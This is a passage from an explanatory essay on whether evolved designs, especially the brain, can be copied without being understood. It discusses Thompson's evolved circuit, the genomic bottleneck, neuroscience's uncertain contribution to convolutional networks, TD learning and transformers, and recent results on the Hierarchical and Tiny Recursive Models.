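The figure is easy to misread, because Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva also found all forty engineering principles somewhere in living things. Biology and technology use the same principles but apply them to different conflicts. The figure also depends on how the researchers classified each phenomenon, and the 2009 paper is not an independent check because two members of the original team wrote it.

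The 12% figure compares what evolution and engineers did separately, so it doesn't measure how often copying succeeds. If it is roughly right, evolved designs should often be new to engineers, which is a reason to study them. But many will depend on fine structure that is hard to manufacture, as nitrogenase does. Some still transfer easily. Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, reports that an endoscope for use inside the skull can be derived "with little change" from the tube a wood wasp lays its eggs through.

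### What a few remembered cases can show

Successful copies end up in hospitals and museums, while most failed ones leave little trace. The attempts to copy nitrogenase are well known partly because success would be so valuable. Suppose people have tried to copy a hundred products of evolution and succeeded with ten. If historians remember nine of the successes and six of the failures, copying will seem to work 60% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. Nobody has a list of all the attempts, so these cases don't show how likely the next one is to succeed.

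These examples can still refute a general rule. Penicillin and Taq show that people can sometimes use an evolved product without understanding it first. Flight shows that people can fail for centuries to copy a working example they can plainly see.

These cases are weaker evidence about hard evolutionary steps, because most of the copied products were probably not hard to evolve. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and many microbes have enzymes that survive heat. GFP-like fluorescence is rarer, and EvolutionaryScale suggests that it was hard to evolve.

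Among these products, nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, is the best candidate for a hard step. All known versions seem to descend from one ancestor, as we would expect if it evolved only once, although a successful early version could also have spread and left no opening for a second. Without nitrogenase, there might be too little usable nitrogen for large animals. If so, any observers would find it on their planet however rarely it evolved, as they would find intelligence. No other product here resembles intelligence in this respect. Chemists have not managed to copy nitrogenase, but Haber and Bosch were making ammonia by a different method almost eighty years before anyone saw the enzyme's structure.

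## How much of an evolved solution must be understood before it can be copied?

Doctors could use penicillin before anyone knew its structure because a living mold made it. Nobody can grow a mind inside a machine, so engineers who want to copy human intelligence have to build it themselves. How much they must understand first depends on which features of the brain the copy has to share.

### Three levels of description

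Neuroscientists often divide the question into levels, a scheme that *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) credits to David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementational level is the physical form in which the procedure runs.

When a pocket calculator adds two numbers, the problem it solves is finding their sum. Its procedure might be to add the rightmost digits, carry anything left over and move one column to the left. Its physical form is a set of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A clerk with a pencil follows the same procedure in a different physical form. A child counting on her fingers solves the same problem by another procedure.

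| Level | What a copier must know | What the copier still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The inputs, the outputs and what counts as success | A procedure, and parts that can run it |
| Algorithmic | The steps and the information they use | Parts that can run the steps |
| Implementational | Every part that matters, how it behaves and what it connects to | A way to make or simulate the parts |

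Copying at the implementational level takes the least insight. Cetus reproduced Taq polymerase atom for atom without knowing why it survives heat. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's comparison of how a biologist and an engineer would study a radio. The biologist collects a hundred radios, snips one transistor out of each and listens for changes in the sound. The engineer traces the components and draws the circuit diagram, which is enough to reproduce the radio. The engineer's method requires knowing what each kind of component does, but no theory of broadcasting. Whole brain emulation would apply this method to a particular brain, by running a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Whether it could work without an understanding of the brain is a separate question.

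Copying at the computational level tells engineers what the system should compute, but it doesn't shorten the search for an algorithm that computes it. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, where workable algorithms are extremely rare, that search is the main difficulty. The algorithmic level would therefore be the most useful one to copy, because engineers could skip the search without having to reproduce the biology. But they would first have to work out the algorithm from a biological mechanism that had no need to evolve to be easy to understand.

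### A circuit that nobody designed

Evolved mechanisms can be very hard to understand even when they are tiny. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) describes a circuit he evolved at the University of Sussex. He used a chip whose cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits, and he restricted the circuit to a corner of 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting zero volts for one and five volts for the other. Thompson did not provide a clock to time the input, which would have made the task trivial. Each cell passes a signal on within five billionths of a second, so the circuit had to use these cells to time waves that last at least tens of thousands of times longer.

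Thompson started with fifty random strings, loaded each onto the real chip and scored the result. The best string survived unchanged, and a computer bred the other 49 members of the next generation by mixing and mutating good strings. After 220 generations the best circuit was still mostly copying its input to its output. After about 4,100 it was faultless. The whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and used 250,000 tests, while there were roughly 10⁵⁴² possible strings. So few tests were enough because the score rewarded small improvements. His earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed.

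To find out which cells mattered, he froze them at constant values and watched for damage. Only 32 of the hundred were doing the work. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. Thompson suspected that they acted on their neighbors through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The cells contain logic gates, which designers intend to be either on or off, but the evolved circuit did not use them that way. (Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* gives the number of working gates as 37. So does Christ's College, Cambridge's *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, which adds that five of them were not connected. The counts agree if Thompson's 32 leaves those five out.)

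Thompson also tried copying the circuit. He loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, where the string that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored full performance. The circuit also made mistakes when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. Copying all 1,800 bits exactly was therefore not enough to reproduce the circuit's behavior, which also depended on the silicon it ran on.

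### Simple function, inscrutable mechanism

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, uses Thompson's circuit as a model of how brains probably work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with roughly the range of human thought.) Evolution exploits any physical effect that helps. Besides its main way of turning inputs into outputs, a neuron probably has dozens of mechanical and chemical side effects that evolution sometimes uses. Byrnes therefore expects that the brain does some useful things in ways that nobody will ever explain, except by running a simulation and seeing that they happen.

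He then argues that engineers don't need the explanation. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a brain circuit is useful, people must be able to describe the regularities that make it useful and write their own code to exploit them. The useful part of the relation between the circuit's inputs and outputs can't be hopelessly complicated, even if the mechanism is.

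Byrnes's main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have long had its connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. Yet after decades of recording and computer modeling, they still cannot fully explain how its activity arises, and the same neuron can behave very differently in different animals. Byrnes takes this account from the book *The Idea of the Brain* and says he did not check its references. The ganglion produces a rhythm, and he points out that a programmer can do the same with one line of Python.

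The same book describes a half-century dispute over how cells in the eye detect movement, with one model based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. A 2017 map of the fly's motion-detecting circuit did not settle it. An engineer who only needs a motion detector can program either model without knowing which is correct. Hanson has made a related argument about artificial ears, which let deaf people hear without simulating the ear's tissue. They reproduce how the ear turns sounds into signals closely enough for most practical purposes.

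Byrnes holds this view most firmly about the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. He regards it as a fairly uniform machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model and uses it to choose actions that bring reward. Any trick in the neocortex that helps with that job must make searches smarter or predictions more accurate, and people can understand improvements of that kind. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, deeper structures where he places instinctive reactions. Natural selection would keep an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499, but there would be no tidy account of what it is for.

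Byrnes concludes that the key principles of human intelligence will be far easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm with a hundred neurons. Anything in the worm might be an accident, or might help in a situation that arises once in five generations. Human intelligence consists of known abilities, such as holding conversations and inventing technology, so researchers know what they are trying to explain. Byrnes expects them to succeed within a few decades, but calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He thinks the neuroscientists who expect to need centuries are talking about explaining every calculation in the brain.

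His argument works best for small circuits. A function can be easy to state but very hard to program. Factoring the product of two large primes is one example, since nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer. Learning from experience as well as a child does is another. An engineer who studies the parts of the neocortex can hope to find functions simple enough to program, which together make up the algorithm of the whole. The harder the original search was, the more likely at least one part does something engineers would not have thought of. They would then have to recognize its function without already having a use for it in mind.

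This difficulty is easy to miss with the ganglion, because everyone knew beforehand that it makes a rhythm. But one line of code that makes a rhythm does only what the programmer specified. The animal's neurons produce more than one rhythm, and hormones alter them. If those changes turned out to matter, an engineer who had specified only "rhythm" would have missed them.

How much researchers must understand also depends on whether the neocortex is as uniform as Byrnes supposes. If it repeats one circuit everywhere, they need to understand that circuit and how the copies connect, which is much less than they would have to learn if each region had special machinery. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes a repeated "canonical" circuit as long-standing speculation. He notes in its favor that the wiring for sight closely resembles the wiring for hearing, although each area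 has peculiarities. Jonas and Kording point to studies that found very varied responses among neurons within a single area.

### Neuroscience applied to a known machine

Byrnes's argument and the radio engineer's method depend on someone working out what the parts do. Jonas and Kording tested the usual methods for doing this on the MOS 6502, a processor that people already understand completely and that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run games from the Atari console, which used a nearly identical chip. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a laboratory animal whose three "behaviors" were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

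Engineering students learn a clear account of how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the units needed to carry it out, such as the one that adds the contents of two small stores called registers. That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The experimenters wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to that account.

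They began by disabling transistors one at a time, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, but these transistors perform simple operations that any program might use. A researcher who concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong would be wrong, because the program on the cartridge makes the machine play that game. The experimenters also looked for tuning, the tendency of a neuron to respond to a particular stimulus. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples they show was directly connected with it.

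Averaging the activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms that looked much like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, detected some real influences between units but missed the obvious effect of the accumulator, the chip's main working store, on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six combined signals. Some of these correctly matched the chip's clock, and one matched the switch between reading and writing memory, but this explained little about how the chip processes information.

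None of the methods revealed the chip's hierarchy of instructions, units and adders, even though the chip should be easier to study than a brain. It has one kind of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and the experimenters could record everything. They warn against generalizing too freely from a chip to a brain. They also think disabling transistors might have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single operation in a brain either.

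The experiment also shows that a wiring map can be enough to copy a system when the behavior of its parts is known. The simulator ran the games because its makers had the connections and already knew how a transistor behaves. They did not have to identify the adders first. Researchers lack an equally complete description of how a neuron behaves.

Jonas and Kording think that if researchers could guess the right structure, testing the guess would be fairly easy, since someone who knows what an adder is can look for one. If the brain is simple, people may eventually guess a correct model, but otherwise guessing and testing may never produce one. Byrnes is hopeful because he expects progress from researchers who start with ideas about useful algorithms and then look for them in the brain. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is weak evidence against that approach, since it mostly tested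 methods that start from the data. But evolved systems may be harder to guess than chips like the 6502, because evolution doesn't work under the restrictions that human designers do. Thompson explains that designers break a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can understand each one.

### How much the genome can specify

The size of the genome limits how much design evolution can have put into the brain, because parents pass most of that design on through their genes. Human DNA has about 3 billion positions, each holding one of four chemical letters. Each letter takes two bits to specify, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte, which he compares to an hour or so of streaming video.

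A full list of the brain's connections would take far more information than the genome can hold. Zador estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full list takes at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the genome's capacity, and it leaves out the strength of each connection.

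A small animal's genome can have room for a full list of its neural connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table showing which neurons connect to which needs about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds 200 million. Human DNA is only about thirty times longer, too short to list the connections in a human brain, so it must contain rules for making them. Even a very short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbors", can wire a grid of any size.

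Someone copying human intelligence has far less to copy than the 460 terabytes in an adult's wiring. At most 750 megabytes of that can be inherited design, because that is the size of the human genome. The rest comes from rules applied over and over, from chance and from experience, and an engineer who wants the learning algorithm rather than a particular person's memories can ignore nearly all of it. The inherited design for the brain is smaller than 750 megabytes, because the genome also builds the rest of the body and much of it has no known function. Genome length is a poor measure of design in any case, since a lungfish has more than forty times as much DNA as a person.

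A small design can still be hard to copy. At fifty characters a line, 750 megabytes is about 15 million lines of code, and one percent of that is 150,000 lines. The combination of the ten-dial lock is hard to find even though it is only about 33 bits long. Short programs can also be hard to understand. Byrnes cites a puzzle about the simplest kind of theoretical computer, in which mathematicians try to determine which programs of a given size eventually stop. A program with five internal states takes fewer than fifty bits to write down. The five-state puzzle was still open when Byrnes wrote, and an online collaboration solved it only in 2024, more than sixty years after Tibor Radó posed the general problem.

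The genome also needs a cell to read it. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* treats genetic "encoding" as a metaphor. A gene yields its usual protein only under normal conditions, in surroundings that supply the right resources. Likewise, the 1,800 bits of Thompson's circuit gave a perfect circuit only on the right piece of silicon. The genome also specifies the proteins that make up the cell, so the cell arguably adds little information of its own, which supports treating the 750 megabytes as a rough upper limit on information. But an engineer who has the complete published sequence still cannot run it. Working out what brain it produces would mean predicting how the proteins fold, how the cells divide and move, and which of them connect.

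### Learning, instinct and the bottleneck

Zador calls the gap between a small genome and a large brain the genomic bottleneck, and he draws a different conclusion from it than Byrnes does. He thinks most animal behavior comes from wiring present at birth, not from a clever learning algorithm, and that this wiring lets animals learn the rest quickly. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and young mice raised by mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents.

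Zador contrasts this with artificial networks. One system for answering questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million labeled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many. Zador attributes the difference to the two processes that shape an animal, evolution over generations and learning within a life. Training a network from random weights has to do the work of both, so he suggests that engineers might as well call it "supervised evolution".

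On this view, a copier should look for the brain's wiring rules as well as its learning rule. Zador thinks the wiring rules may be worth having because little information gets through the genomic bottleneck, so evolution may have favored general rules that work for many tasks. That would explain why the brain areas for sight and hearing look alike. He also hoped that electron microscopes would soon show the details of cortical wiring. He saw no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse brain lacks. If that is right, researchers could study much of the design in mice.

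Byrnes can accept most of this, because he puts the instincts in the brainstem and hypothalamus and thinks a machine can manage without most of them. The main disagreement is about the cortex. Zador gives the example of face recognition, which has its own cortical area. Damage to that area causes a lasting loss of the ability, even though each person has to learn individual faces. If language and reasoning depend on inherited structure of that kind, someone who copied only a general learning rule would have to make up for the missing structure in some other way, perhaps with much more data. Zador also argued that only a machine structured like a brain could match people at everything they do. That was easier to believe in 2019 than it is now that language models, whose layout only loosely resembles the cortex, can hold conversations and write programs.

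Shuvaev and his colleagues, including Zador, later tested whether a small "genome" can hold the wiring for a skill. They used a large artificial network to perform a task, such as recognizing handwritten digits, and a smaller one to serve as the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one produced the strength of the connection between them. It had far fewer weights than the connections it generated, so it could not simply memorize them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to imitate the resulting weights, and then rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle, five hundred times for the digit task, and measured how well a newly generated large network performed before it had any training of its own.

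| Task | Connection strengths and other settings in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full training, without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network that learned the video game BeamRider by reinforcement still played almost perfectly from its first game after researchers compressed it about 3,500-fold. In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary networks often found odd ways to earn the reward, such as sliding along on their backs, whereas networks generated from a small genome ran normally. The compression seems to have removed solutions that depended on quirks of the task.

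The inherited skill gave the networks higher performance at the start, but they then improved along the same path as any other network. A network generated from a genome fitted to digits learned pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer from photographs to images of house numbers worked better. The compressed version did as well as a direct copy of all the weights, and it learned faster than the direct copy when the researchers transferred only the first two layers.

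A compression of a few hundred or a few thousand times is also far below the 600,000 that a human brain would require. The researchers expect the small network to grow much more slowly than the large one, so the ratio might improve with size, but they did not test anything near brain scale. In each cycle they also copied what the large network had learned back into the genome, which natural selection cannot do because an animal's experience does not rewrite its genes in this way. The experiment therefore shows that short descriptions of some skilled networks exist, and that engineers can find them if they can train the full network and read all its weights, but nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

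## How much of today's AI design was taken from the brain?

Neuroscience-inspired design is a looser kind of copying that uses principles from the brain without reproducing a particular brain, so it doesn't require engineers to read a human brain's wiring. Artificial neural networks began this way. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, showed that networks of simplified nerve cells could compute logical functions. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed a way for such a network to learn from its mistakes. Nearly every leading AI system is now a neural network.

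People disagree about how much else came from the brain. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* that a great deal did. Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The paper starts from an assumption close to the Hard Intelligence scenario, that the space of possible designs is vast and very few of them work, and concludes that engineers should look closely at the one design known to work. Neuroscience can suggest new algorithms, and it can show that an existing algorithm deserves more effort if researchers find that the brain uses it too. Hassabis and his colleagues want to borrow the brain's goals and procedures, and they care much less about its biological machinery.

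Samuel Gershman, a Harvard neuroscientist, reviews much of the same history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), but concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain and that most ideas went from AI to neuroscience. To judge whether borrowing an idea from the brain saved engineers any searching, we need to know whether the neuroscience came first, whether the designers used it, and whether the system performs worse without the borrowed feature.

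### Convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some, called simple cells, responded to a bar or edge of light at one place on the retina. Others, called complex cells, responded to the same kind of edge anywhere in a larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network that alternates layers of units modeled on these two kinds of cell, so that later layers detect larger and more complicated shapes. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with a similar layout to read handwritten zip codes. Networks of this kind, called convolutional networks, dominated computer vision in the 2010s.

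Convolutional networks need few weights because they use the same detector everywhere in the picture. Suppose a detector looks for an edge in a 5 by 5 patch of a picture that is 28 by 28 pixels. The patch fits in 24 × 24 = 576 positions. A network that learned a separate detector for each position would need 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights, while a convolutional network needs 25. What it learns about edges in one part of the picture also applies to the rest.

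Fukushima used Hubel and Wiesel's earlier work, but Gershman points out that the cells in the cat were not copies of one another. They preferred patterns of different shapes, and the patch of the visual field that each cell responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees. In a later paper, which Fukushima did not cite, Hubel and Wiesel reported that these patches grow with distance from the center of gaze. The identical copies in Fukushima's network were an engineer's simplification, and they are why the network takes little computation to train. Following the cat more faithfully would probably have produced a worse network.

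The borrowed convolutional structure also matters less as data becomes plentiful, because a network can learn from the data what the structure would have provided. In 2020 researchers at Google applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images, and left out nearly all of the convolutional structure. With about 1.3 million training images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 300 million, it matched or beat them.

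### Temporal-difference learning

A program that plays chess receives its reward at the end of the game and has to work out which earlier moves deserved it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, does not wait for the end. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of the total future reward it expects from each situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r, it corrects the old estimate:

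V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the program's previous prediction and its new one after one more step. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap each update closes, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose a dog has learned that a tone means food, so that V(tone) = 1. An experimenter now shows a light before the tone and gives no food. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the value of the light rises from 0 to 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0) = 0.09. Animals do learn this way, and psychologists call it second-order conditioning. A rule that learned only from food could not explain it. Hassabis and colleagues say this effect was particularly relevant to the development of TD learning.

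Gershman doubts that the animal data suggested temporal-difference (TD) learning. Sutton and Barto wrote about conditioning in 1981 and 1990, with largely the same experiments to go on both times. He argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, TD learning would have appeared in 1981. Sutton and Barto took years to clarify the problem of learning from delayed reward, and the solution then gave them a better model of animal learning. Programmers had already used similar methods with some success, without knowing why they worked.

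The best-known link to the brain came in 1997, when Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys resembles the quantity in the bracket. The cells fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts the juice, they fire at the signal instead, and they go quiet if the juice fails to come. The algorithm was about a decade old by then, so this is a case of neuroscience confirming an algorithm that engineers already had, although people sometimes say that dopamine inspired reinforcement learning.

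Part of the disagreement is about words, because Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as neuroscience. On that definition, TD learning did draw on neuroscience, since it drew on work with trained animals, though it took almost nothing from recordings of neurons. In Sutton's own 1988 tests, TD methods predicted more accurately than methods that wait for the final outcome, which supports the algorithm regardless of where it came from.

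### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It stored past moments of play and trained on a random selection of them instead of only the latest. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories about the hippocampus directly inspired this method, called experience replay. According to these theories, the hippocampus records new events after a single exposure and replays them during rest and sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually.

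The theory they rely on, from 1995, came partly out of AI. Its proposers wanted to explain how brains avoid a fault of artificial networks, which tend to lose one skill while learning the next. Replay was already in use in AI by then. Long-Ji Lin, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced it to reinforcement learning in the early 1990s because he thought it wasteful to use an experience once and throw it away. Neuroscience did have a general form of the idea first, since David Marr suggested in 1971 that the hippocampus passes the day's events on to the cortex. DeepMind's designers knew the neuroscience and described the method as biologically inspired, but they could also have taken it from their own field.

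In DeepMind's tests, the program's score on the game Breakout fell from about 317 to about 10 without replay. Consecutive moments in one game are very similar, which makes them poor training material, and replay is one way to supply more varied examples. In 2016 DeepMind got that variety without replay, by training game-playing programs on many copies of a game running in parallel.

### The transformer

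The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, underlies today's language models. It represents each word in a passage as a list of numbers. In every layer, it scores how relevant each word is to each of the others, then uses the scores to update each word with a weighted average of information from the rest. In "the dog buried the bone and forgot where it was", the word "it" might draw most of its information from "bone". Earlier language networks worked through a sentence one word at a time, and the researchers wanted to process all the words at once, which suits the chips that train such networks.

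This operation is called attention, which Hassabis and colleagues count among AI's borrowings from neuroscience. Some of the work they describe has a good claim to be a borrowing. Primates look at a scene one region at a time, and in 2014 DeepMind built networks that process an image in successive "glimpses" and select the location of the next one. The transformer's connection to neuroscience is much weaker. A person's attention is limited and moves from one thing to another, while a transformer compares every word with all the words available to it, many times over in parallel. Its design contains no identifiable piece of neuroscience that anyone could remove to measure its effect.

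Ideas may also pass from AI to neuroscience. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, urges neuroscientists to investigate whether principles behind generative AI, such as attention, also operate in brains.

### Why looking at the brain is rarely enough

Gershman thinks this pattern arises because measurements of a brain do not reveal the principles behind them, so a researcher has to know what kind of structure to look for. Neuroscientists took their theory of efficient coding from Claude Shannon's work on communication, which did not come from recording neurons. They took their analysis of vision from the mathematics of waves, and some models of memory from physics. Orville Wright made a similar remark about watching birds, that the trick becomes visible to people who already know it. If so, copying a design from the brain also requires inventing the theory needed to recognize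 it, which could be most of the effort.

He suggests a more modest use for neuroscience, which he calls convergence. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the engineers are probably on the right track. The test can be wrong, since the brain may not use a good algorithm or may seem to use a bad one.

Both sides may underestimate one way the brain influenced AI. For much of the last century, most AI researchers worked on programs that manipulate symbols by logical rules. According to Hassabis and colleagues, a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the 1980s first appreciated what training multilayer networks could mean for intelligence. They had a reason to persist whatever their current results, because brains also consist of many simple units working in parallel. The brain did not show them how to train a network, but it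 gave them grounds for thinking that some network of this general kind would work.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* casts doubt on most kinds of borrowing. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Then computation became cheaper, and a general method that made use of it, usually search or learning, overtook the carefully designed program. His examples include Go, speech recognition, computer vision, and chess, where massive search beat programs full of expert knowledge.

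Sutton objected to building in knowledge about the world and about how people think. He wanted machines that "can discover like we can", and thought that engineers should build in only the methods for discovering. He would let them copy the rule by which a brain learns, but not what it has learned. That permits TD learning, which he invented. It gives engineers less reason to copy the inherited wiring that Zador thinks animals depend on, since a general method with enough data and computation should find an equivalent.

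The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that year that convolutional networks are a counterexample, because a person built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture. The later result with 300 million images supports Sutton's view, while the result with 1.3 million supports Brooks's. Sutton also assumes that enough data and computation will become available. A structure copied from the brain would probably help most where examples are few.

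### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe HRM, a small network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. They modeled it on the finding that some areas of the cortex work slowly and abstractly while others handle rapid detail. HRM has a slow module and a fast one. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. Then the slow module updates once, using the result, and the fast module starts again from there. The network produces its answer from the slow module's state. After each pass, it can feed its state back in and try to improve the answer, up to sixteen times.

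HRM, which has 27 million weights and was trained on about a thousand tasks, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1. Each task in this benchmark shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger language model, scored 34.5%. Other systems already did much better, but they were far larger than HRM, which became famous for its small size.

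ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested which parts of HRM contributed to its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the researchers replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's, although HRM used more computation. Repeated refinement of the answer mattered far more. Training with one round of refinement instead of none added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

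Much of HRM's performance also came from a training method that was not based on the brain. The network trained on the worked examples from the tasks it was later tested on, but not on the test answers. When the researchers removed all the other training tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% with those tasks included. It cannot attempt a puzzle whose identifying label was not in its training data.

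Two months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal, removed most of the remaining biology. *Less is More* replaced the two modules with one two-layer network that does both jobs. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) still carries two states from step to step, but she explains them without reference to the cortex: one holds the current answer and the other holds the working. Using one network instead of two raised accuracy on very hard Sudokus from 82.4% to 87.4%.

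The largest gain came from removing a training shortcut that its designers had defended partly as biologically plausible. Engineers normally train a looped network by tracing the error back through every step of the loop. Wang and colleagues traced it only through the last step of each module. They gave a mathematical justification, and argued that the shortcut saves memory and that a brain is unlikely to trace errors back through time. In TRM, tracing the error back through a whole cycle of seven steps raised Sudoku accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%.

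### Results from 2026

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the hierarchy further by comparing one shared module with two separate ones of the same total size. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while the separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting a simple grid simulation.

In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) went further and merged the two states into one. Other researchers' single-state networks had done about as well as HRM, but when Jolicoeur-Martineau tried a single state in TRM, accuracy on very hard Sudokus fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. In their design, each part of the state keeps a running average of the network's outputs, with some parts changing quickly and others slowly, and the network reads its answer only from the slow parts. Without the averaging, the network memorized the training Sudokus and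 solved only 55% of new ones. The table compares the three designs using the papers' reported figures, with two attempts allowed on each ARC task.

| System | Weights in the network | Very hard Sudokus | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5 to 7 million | 87.4% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Single-state version | 5 to 7 million | 92.1% | 50.0% | 8.3% |

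HRM and TRM are larger than they look. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) counts about 449 million additional trained parameters in both models, used to store an entry for each variant of each puzzle.

One part of the original idea, mixing fast and slow processing, does help. When Glass and colleagues gave every part of the state the same speed, accuracy on Sudoku fell by 9 points. They suggest that the slow parts keep the network from memorizing. But engineers had built networks with several speeds long before HRM, so even this result doesn't show that the brain was needed as a source.

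Language may be different, but the evidence conflicts. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of HRM with a billion weights on text. It scored 84.5% on school mathematics problems and 60.7% on a broad exam, while an ordinary transformer with the same training computation scored 75.1% and 53.2%. Sapient's own staff did much of this work, and nobody outside the project appears to have repeated it. The company had also relaxed the training shortcut, tracing errors back through as many as five steps.

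Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* that separate fast and slow states gave mixed or negative results in language models of 730 million weights. They got clearer gains by looping only the middle layers. Their result makes the loop a likelier explanation of HRM-Text's gains than the hierarchy, though it does not refute HRM-Text, which gives each module its own weights.

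### A new round of borrowing

In a 2023 paper on what they call NeuroAI, Zador and more than twenty co-authors, including LeCun and Kording, proposed borrowing more from the brain. They want engineers to turn from language and games to abilities that people share with other animals, such as moving through a cluttered world and coping with surprises. Evolution worked on these abilities for hundreds of millions of years before language appeared, and machines are still clumsy at many of them.

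Their proposed measure is an "embodied Turing test". An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build dams in a simulated or physical world as competently as a real one. Engineers could begin with simpler animals and work upward. The proposal also includes shared simulated bodies, researchers trained in both fields, and more money for basic neuroscience. A related proposal, *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025), would add actions, a memory for particular events and a more hierarchical structure to existing language models.

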